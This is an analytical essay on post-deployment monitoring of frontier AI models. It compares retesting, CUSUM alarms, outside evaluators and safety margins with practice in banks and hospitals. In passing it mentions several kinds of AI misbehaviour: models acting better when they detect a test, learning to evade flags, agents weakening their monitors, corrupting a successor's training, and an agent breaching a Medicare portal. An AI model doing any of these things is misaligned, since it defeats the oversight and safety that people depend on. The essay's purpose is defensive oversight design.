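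DeepMind decides when to reassess a model mainly by its capability. It does a full assessment before first releasing a new frontier model to the public. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version is meaningfully more capable and the company believes the increase could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. To decide, staff look at features such as the model's size and its benchmark results after each round of further training, and may run shorter versions of the tests for dangerous capabilities. Incidents after release can also lead the company to revise a safety case. DeepMind reviews its safety framework at least once a year.

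This rule suits arguments that a model cannot do something, because a rise in ability would make them false. It suits tests of safeguards less well, because they can become outdated while the model stays the same. It also relies on general benchmarks to show when a more specific test is due, so a narrow improvement that barely changes those benchmarks might not trigger that test.

Anthropic has taken another approach to carrying evidence forward. In a 2025 report, it argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic applied the same conclusion to future models within a stated scope. Under such a rule, an argument lapses when a model falls outside the scope, however long that takes. This fits how the evidence ages better than a four-month limit does,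 provided that outsiders can tell where the scope ends.

Barrett and colleagues would combine several triggers for retesting: an update to the model, a jump in ability, a wider range of uses, or news of a new threat. This seems sensible because each trigger covers something the others miss. All four depend on someone noticing a change, so a maximum time between tests would be a useful addition.

The wording of such rules now has some legal weight. Stelling and colleagues explain that companies can show compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to give regulators a safety framework that meets certain criteria. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The researchers scored 12 companies' frameworks against practices from other high-risk industries.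 Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. One reason for the low scores was the frequent use of phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", since a company that says only that it may test more often has not committed to doing so.

### How far the comparison with banks and hospitals holds

AI developers have some advantages over the banks and hospitals in the earlier cases. A developer knows when it replaces one model with another, whereas Google had no notice of when flu searches would stop matching the official figures. The developer can also test the new model before anyone uses it, and keep the old one to run both on the same questions.

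Testers can collect results quickly too, while a heart unit may wait years for enough deaths to check a risk score. Testers can also create conditions that have not yet occurred in real use, which a backtest cannot do. This gives direct evidence about the earlier formula's f, the failure rate after a change.

A model's results can drift even when its weights are fixed. EuroSCORE and the four hospital systems that Kopanitsa followed did not change, but their predicted probabilities became less accurate.

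Many people use models whose weights are not fixed. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that applications often depend on a model that another company maintains and may update without notice. Mirto and colleagues note that an agent's behaviour can drift even without an update, as it stores memories and as the work around it changes. A test of a newly installed agent may therefore be a poor guide to how it behaves after six months in an office.

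Rerunning tests also helps less with the worst failures, because they are rare. Suppose a model causes a serious incident once in 10 million uses. A test of 60,000 typical uses would have about a 0.6% chance of including one, while a billion real uses would produce about 100. Testers can improve their chances by concentrating on dangerous situations, but they may miss the ones that matter, as UBS did in its stress tests.

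A model may respond to the test itself, which has no close parallel in VaR or heart surgery. The nearest case is subprime lending, where loans got worse while the recorded facts that investors relied on looked as good as before. A developer that trains its models to do well on a benchmark can unintentionally create the same kind of gap between measured and actual quality, and so can a model that behaves better when it recognises a test.

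This also limits the usefulness of frequent retesting. A bank can compare its VaR with its losses every day without making the comparison less informative. But if an AI developer runs the same safety questions every week and adjusts the model each time it fails, the score will rise while becoming less and less informative about how the model handles other questions.

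## Designing monitoring for AI systems from these cases

Tests become less informative when they are repeated, so an AI developer also needs to monitor what its model does in real use. Before monitoring starts, someone has to decide what to count, how large a rise should trigger an alarm, who may dismiss the alarm, and what happens if nobody dismisses it. Banks, hospitals and retailers have faced the same decisions, and an AI developer could easily repeat some of their mistakes.

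### What to count

The obvious thing to count is failures, but rare failures take a very long time to count. Suppose reviewers at a company read a random sample of an AI agent's tasks and label each one a success or a failure. To detect a rise in the failure rate from p₀ to p₁, they need about

n = (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

labelled tasks. The number 1.645 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise.

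| Rise in the failure rate | Labelled tasks needed | Time at 200 reviews a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 70 | Less than a day |
| 1% to 2% | 800 | 4 days |
| 1% to 1.2% | 16,000 | 12 weeks |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 8,000 | 6 weeks |
| 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000 | 800,000 | 11 years |

Reviewers' ability to detect a rise in failures depends more on the number of failures than on the number of tasks. In 800 tasks, they should expect 8 failures at a rate of 1% and 16 at a rate of 2%. If they raise an alarm at 13 or more, they will do so about 6% of the time when the rate is still 1% and about 81% of the time when it has doubled. To detect a doubling of any rare failure this reliably, they need enough tasks to expect about eight failures at the normal rate, and heart units had the same difficulty with deaths.

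A second AI model can read far more tasks than people can. Suppose it flags 90% of failures and 0.1% of harmless tasks. If failures occur once in 100,000 tasks, in 890,000 tasks it flags about 8 failures and 890 harmless tasks. Reviewers can check these roughly 900 tasks in less than five days.

This works only while the monitor keeps catching 90% of failures. If a new agent fails in ways that the monitor misses, the count of confirmed failures drops and the agent seems safer. So the company also has to test the monitor, for example by planting known failures. If it plants 50 and the monitor catches 45, the true detection rate could still be anywhere from about 78% to 97%. OpenAI recently ran a stress test of a monitor with METR and has provisionally agreed to another, according to a statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

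### Finding a leading indicator that tracks harm

Because serious failures are rare, a company also needs leading indicators, which are signals available before outcomes are known. Missing inputs were a promising indicator in hospitals, where diagnoses arrive late. *Validation is not enough* found that they were associated with worse calibration in all 12 versions of its analysis. Another plausible indicator, how often staff acknowledged or overrode alerts, had no clear relation to calibration in either of the two systems that recorded it.

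An AI company might watch how often an agent's actions are blocked, how often it asks for access it doesn't need, or how often users complain. To show that such an indicator tracks serious harm, the company needs past incidents to compare it with, and it may have only a few. Suppose it has had four serious incidents, and one indicator was high before three of them. If that indicator is high in 20% of weeks anyway, the chance that it would be high before at least three of the four by luck is only 2.7%. But if the company tried 20 unrelated indicators, the chance that at least one would match this well by luck is about 42%. Google took a similar risk on a far larger scale when it searched 50 million queries for ones that tracked flu.

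Minor failures happen more often than severe ones, so a company can use them to test an indicator properly. But minor and severe failures may have different causes, so an indicator that predicts careless coding errors may be no help in detecting an agent that hides what it is doing.

### When to raise an alarm

The Basel backtest does not use the dates of exceptions, so it reacts slowly when losses cluster. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page developed in the 1950s, reacts faster because it adds up recent bad results without letting old good ones offset them.

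Suppose reviewers check 200 tasks a day and normally find two failures, a rate of 1%. They want to know soon if the rate doubles to four a day. Each day they add the number of failures to a running total and subtract 3, which is halfway between two and four. If the total falls below zero, they reset it to zero. In symbols,

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 3),

where xₜ is the number of failures on day t and Sₜ is the running total. They raise an alarm when the total reaches 7.

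| Day | Failures | Failures minus 3 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | +2 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | +3 | 5 |
| 7 | 5 | +2 | 7 (alarm) |

While the rate is normal, the total falls by an average of one point a day and keeps returning to zero. After the rate doubles, the total rises by an average of one point a day. The next table shows how different alarm rules would perform if failures were independent.

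| Rule | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, alarm at 5 | 6 months | 5 days |
| CUSUM, alarm at 7 | 2.4 years | 7 days |
| CUSUM, alarm at 10 | 24 years | 10 days |
| Alarm on any day with 8 or more failures | 2.5 years | 20 days |

Raising the threshold by one point roughly doubles the time between false alarms and adds about a day to the delay. The single-day rule has almost as many false alarms as the CUSUM with a threshold of 7, but takes almost three times as long to detect a doubling of the failure rate. The CUSUM is worse at detecting changes smaller than the one it was designed for. If the rate rises only to 1.5%, reviewers find an average of three failures a day, the same number they subtract each day, and the alarm takes several times as long.

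False alarms also add up across charts. A company with 50 charts for different kinds of failure, each with a threshold of 7, would have a false alarm about every 18 days. Its staff might start to ignore the alarms, as nurses may do with sepsis alerts. Raising the threshold to 10 would reduce false alarms to about one every six months, but each real doubling would take three more days to detect.

A chart that compares the old rate with the average of everything since monitoring began takes longer to detect a change that comes late. Boniece, Horváth and Trapani (2026) explain in *Online detection of distributional changes for time series in metric spaces* that this happens because most of the data in that average come from before the change. In the example, if the rate doubles after a normal year, the average number of failures a day rises only from 2 to 2.05 in the next ten days. Their method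 compares the baseline with many recent periods of different lengths, and it can detect changes in the whole pattern of the data as well as in the average. They applied it to exchange rates, electricity prices and air traffic, not to AI systems. Like any such method, it doesn't show whether a change is harmful.

If the company keeps updating the baseline rate from recent weeks, a slow rise soon counts as normal, just as a short data window at Instacart would make a temporary shortage look permanent. A fixed baseline avoids this, but it eventually goes out of date for harmless reasons. Reviewers can use both baselines and investigate when the two give different results.

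### When the measurement is close to the threshold

Some important quantities can only be estimated roughly, so it matters what a company does when an estimate falls just short of a threshold. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version of the report described an overall speed-up above 2 as plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

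Suppose the standard error of that estimate is 0.2. A rule that triggers an alarm when the estimate exceeds 2 would not trigger at 1.97, although the true value would have a roughly 44% chance of being above 2. A rule that requires 95% confidence that the true value is below 2 would trigger at about 1.67. The second rule is safer for a severe risk, and it also gives the company a reason to measure more precisely. If the company halves the standard error to 0.1, the estimate can rise to about 1.84 before the alarm triggers.

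METR (2026) had asked for changes that would help with this in its May 2026 review of Anthropic's February report on risks from automated research. It recommended surveying more employees about how they use the models, giving them more detailed answer options, and reporting other leading indicators. METR agreed with the report's conclusion that catastrophic risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that was not available until after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key area of research.

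### Who may dismiss an alarm

The people who receive an alarm often have reasons to dismiss it, some of them good. In March 2020, US regulators did not want to raise banks' capital requirements in the middle of a crash, but they also removed the exceptions from the count. An AI company can avoid that mistake by keeping every alarm on record, even if a senior manager is allowed to postpone the response. The record should include the manager's name and reasons, and someone whose bonus or launch date doesn't depend on the model should review the decision by a fixed date.

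In autumn 2026, AI companies began to give outsiders a role in such judgements. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's and publish its risk assessments. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto the team's findings, but it can require redactions within preset categories and decides what falls into them. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

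Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the OpenAI agreements. The table compares them with Anthropic's.

| Evaluator and company | Team or duration | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic can require redactions in preset categories |
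| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Within an agreed scope, from training to internal use | OpenAI may request redactions; information from talks with employees needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models, selected tests, and transcripts | OpenAI may request redactions; no results about models used only inside the company |

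Mowshowitz welcomes the OpenAI pilots but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Transluce also says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's, and that it can ask for more but OpenAI decides. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the restrictions might prevent Apollo Research from reaching a definite finding. Both groups may tell the public how the restrictions affected their conclusions, so readers should at least be able to tell whether a group looked and found nothing or was unable to look.

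Deeper access doesn't always produce a report that outsiders can check. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms, which let Anthropic veto the whole review. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic redacted nothing. METR saw far more for its study of how fast AI research was accelerating, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. METR did publish a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. When a UK parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to provide the full report and accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify.

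Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges is right about authority. When a bank has too many exceptions, its supervisor can raise its capital requirement, but when METR thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold, it could only publish its disagreement. Publishing it still gave regulators and customers information they would not otherwise have had. An evaluator with legal powers but no inside access might have missed the problem.

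Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that the accord behind these deadlines is not binding. By contrast, Mirto and colleagues note that EU law requires manufacturers to monitor medical devices after they go on sale.

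The companies will therefore have to choose auditors before the control standards exist. Cotra (2026) describes a more basic difficulty in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*: there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies seldom make standardised claims that an auditor could prove wrong. So an AI auditor may first have to decide what to measure, whereas a bank's auditor can compare a VaR with the next day's loss. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish their evidence so that researchers can develop standards.

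### What should happen after an alarm

Preset responses to alarms save time and make the alarms harder to dismiss. The Basel multiplier rises by preset amounts from the fifth exception to the tenth, and the FDA lets makers of medical software describe planned changes and their tests in advance. An AI company could decide beforehand that one alarm automatically removes an agent's permission to make payments and that a second within a week takes the agent out of use.

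The company then needs a fallback. During the pandemic, some retailers replaced their failing demand models with moving averages. An AI company can return to an earlier version of its model, but the evidence for that version is also old, and attackers may since have found new ways around its safeguards. The company can also return work to people if it has enough trained staff. If an agent answers 5,000 customer requests a day and a person can answer 50, a company with 20 trained staff can handle only a fifth of the requests, so it has to decide in advance which ones come first.

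The company should find out what went wrong before retraining the model, because retraining can do harm. Refitting the kidney score to patients whom doctors had successfully treated, for example, would have withdrawn treatment from similar patients. Staff can start by running the current model and its predecessor on old and new tasks. If both fail more often on the new tasks, the tasks have probably changed. If only the current model does badly, the update is the likely cause. If neither fails more often than before, reviewers may have become stricter or someone may have changed the monitor.

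Retraining on flagged failures carries an additional risk with AI models, because a model may learn to avoid being flagged without behaving better. A developer should therefore keep some tests out of training and use them to check whether the model's behavior has improved.

Sometimes the right response is to slow down. According to Cotra, OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, after a series of incidents in 2026. Outsiders can check a commitment to slow down more easily if the company states in advance what will trigger and end it. In some cases, AI agents have weakened the systems that monitor them, so a company should keep its logs and alarms where the agents can't change them.

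### Telling people outside the company

An alert that only one company sees can't help others who use the same model. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a portal for Australian Medicare data, but the government did not learn of it until September (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, 2026). By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June (*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, Fortune, 2026). Publishing the cases was useful, but during the months of delay other companies and governments could not check their own systems for the same problems.

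A company could tell the people affected and the relevant authority about a fault within a few days, and publish its full analysis after repairing it. Delaying the full report is reasonable because early accounts are often wrong and details of an unrepaired weakness can help attackers, but these reasons don't justify a delay in telling the people affected.

Disclosure is weakest for models that a company uses only internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise during internal use, long before release, for instance if a model tries to corrupt its successor's training. Tests of the finished model would come too late to catch this. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, but its agreement prevents it from publishing the results. The committee that oversees safety at OpenAI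 will receive Transluce's findings in full.

### Limiting harm before anyone notices

A monitor can detect a change only after it has begun. The number of failures before the company responds is roughly

failure rate × uses per day × days until the company responds.

Monitoring shortens the time a company takes to notice and withdraw a faulty model, and staged release reduces how much people use the model in that time. Suppose a new model fails seriously in 1 of every 1,000 uses, people would use it a million times a day, and the company needs three days to notice and withdraw it. Releasing it to everyone at once would cause about 3,000 serious failures, while releasing it to 1% of users first would cause about 30. If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty update to 1% of the 8.5 million computers it crashed in 2024, about 85,000 would have failed.

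A small first stage of a release reveals only large problems. At 10,000 uses a day, it would take 80 days to detect a doubling from 1 failure in 100,000 uses, even if reviewers could label every use. A week without apparent problems rules out a disaster, but a company that then widens the release may still have missed a moderate increase in a rare failure.

Fixed limits on what a model may do are more reliable because they work even if the monitor fails. If an agent can pay up to $20,000 of invoices a day and the company takes three days to notice a fault, it can't lose more than $60,000 from those payments. The drawback is that people have to handle any invoices above the limit. Zillow lacked such a limit when it bought homes three times as fast as it sold them.

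Such limits should also cover internal use. DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro applied to "internal deployment", but *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* notes that it was unclear whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The possible damage is much greater if it meant all employees, since some of them maintain Search, Android and Gmail.

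Stress scenarios help a company decide how strict its limits should be. Testers might switch off the monitor, give an agent false instructions from a hacked account, or connect it to a tool it has never used. These tests measure how badly things could go after a change, without anyone having to predict when the change will come. UBS weakened its own scenarios by discarding the harshest assumptions as unrealistic. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case recommend that outsiders draw up their own list of ways harm could occur and compare it with the developer's. The reviewers' own list included a model quietly weakening safety systems that its successor then exploits, and staff gradually coming to rely on AI too much. No list will include everything, which is the main reason to leave a margin.

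### Continuous monitoring, periodic review or wide margins

The surge in sepsis alerts in spring 2020 is an argument for continuous monitoring, because a yearly review would have missed it. The main drawbacks are labour and false alarms. If each review takes 15 minutes, 200 reviews a day keep about seven people busy full-time, and that is enough for only one CUSUM chart of a fairly common failure. Continuous monitoring also gives false reassurance if nobody knows which failures to look for.

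A periodic review gives experts time to question the monitoring itself and to compare companies by the same method. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and the assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. The report appeared in May, when its evidence was two months old. If changes come at random times, they go undiscovered for an average of six months under a yearly review and six weeks under a quarterly one, plus the time the review takes. More frequent reviews require more work. The outside review of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months, although it covered a single argument about one model.

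Wide safety margins are the only one of these approaches that works before anyone has noticed a change. In 1998, a multiplier of three kept about 40 banks' capital above their losses even though many of their VaRs were wrong. But a margin costs money every day, even when nothing goes wrong. A company that withholds a useful ability because it might become dangerous loses customers to competitors that offer it, and will be tempted to narrow the margin after each year without problems. No one knows how wide the margin should be, either. DeepMind's buffer between alert thresholds and critical levels depends on how fast models improve, and that pace can change too.

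The best mix of monitoring, safety margins, access limits and periodic reviews depends on how quickly a failure becomes visible and whether anyone can undo it. When an agent gives a customer the wrong refund, the company usually finds out soon and can correct it, so continuous monitoring with a low alarm threshold should be enough. When a model might help someone make a biological weapon, a single failure could be catastrophic, and the failure rate is too low to measure. Safety margins and strict access limits then matter most, with periodic reviews to check whether the margins are still wide enough for the newest models.
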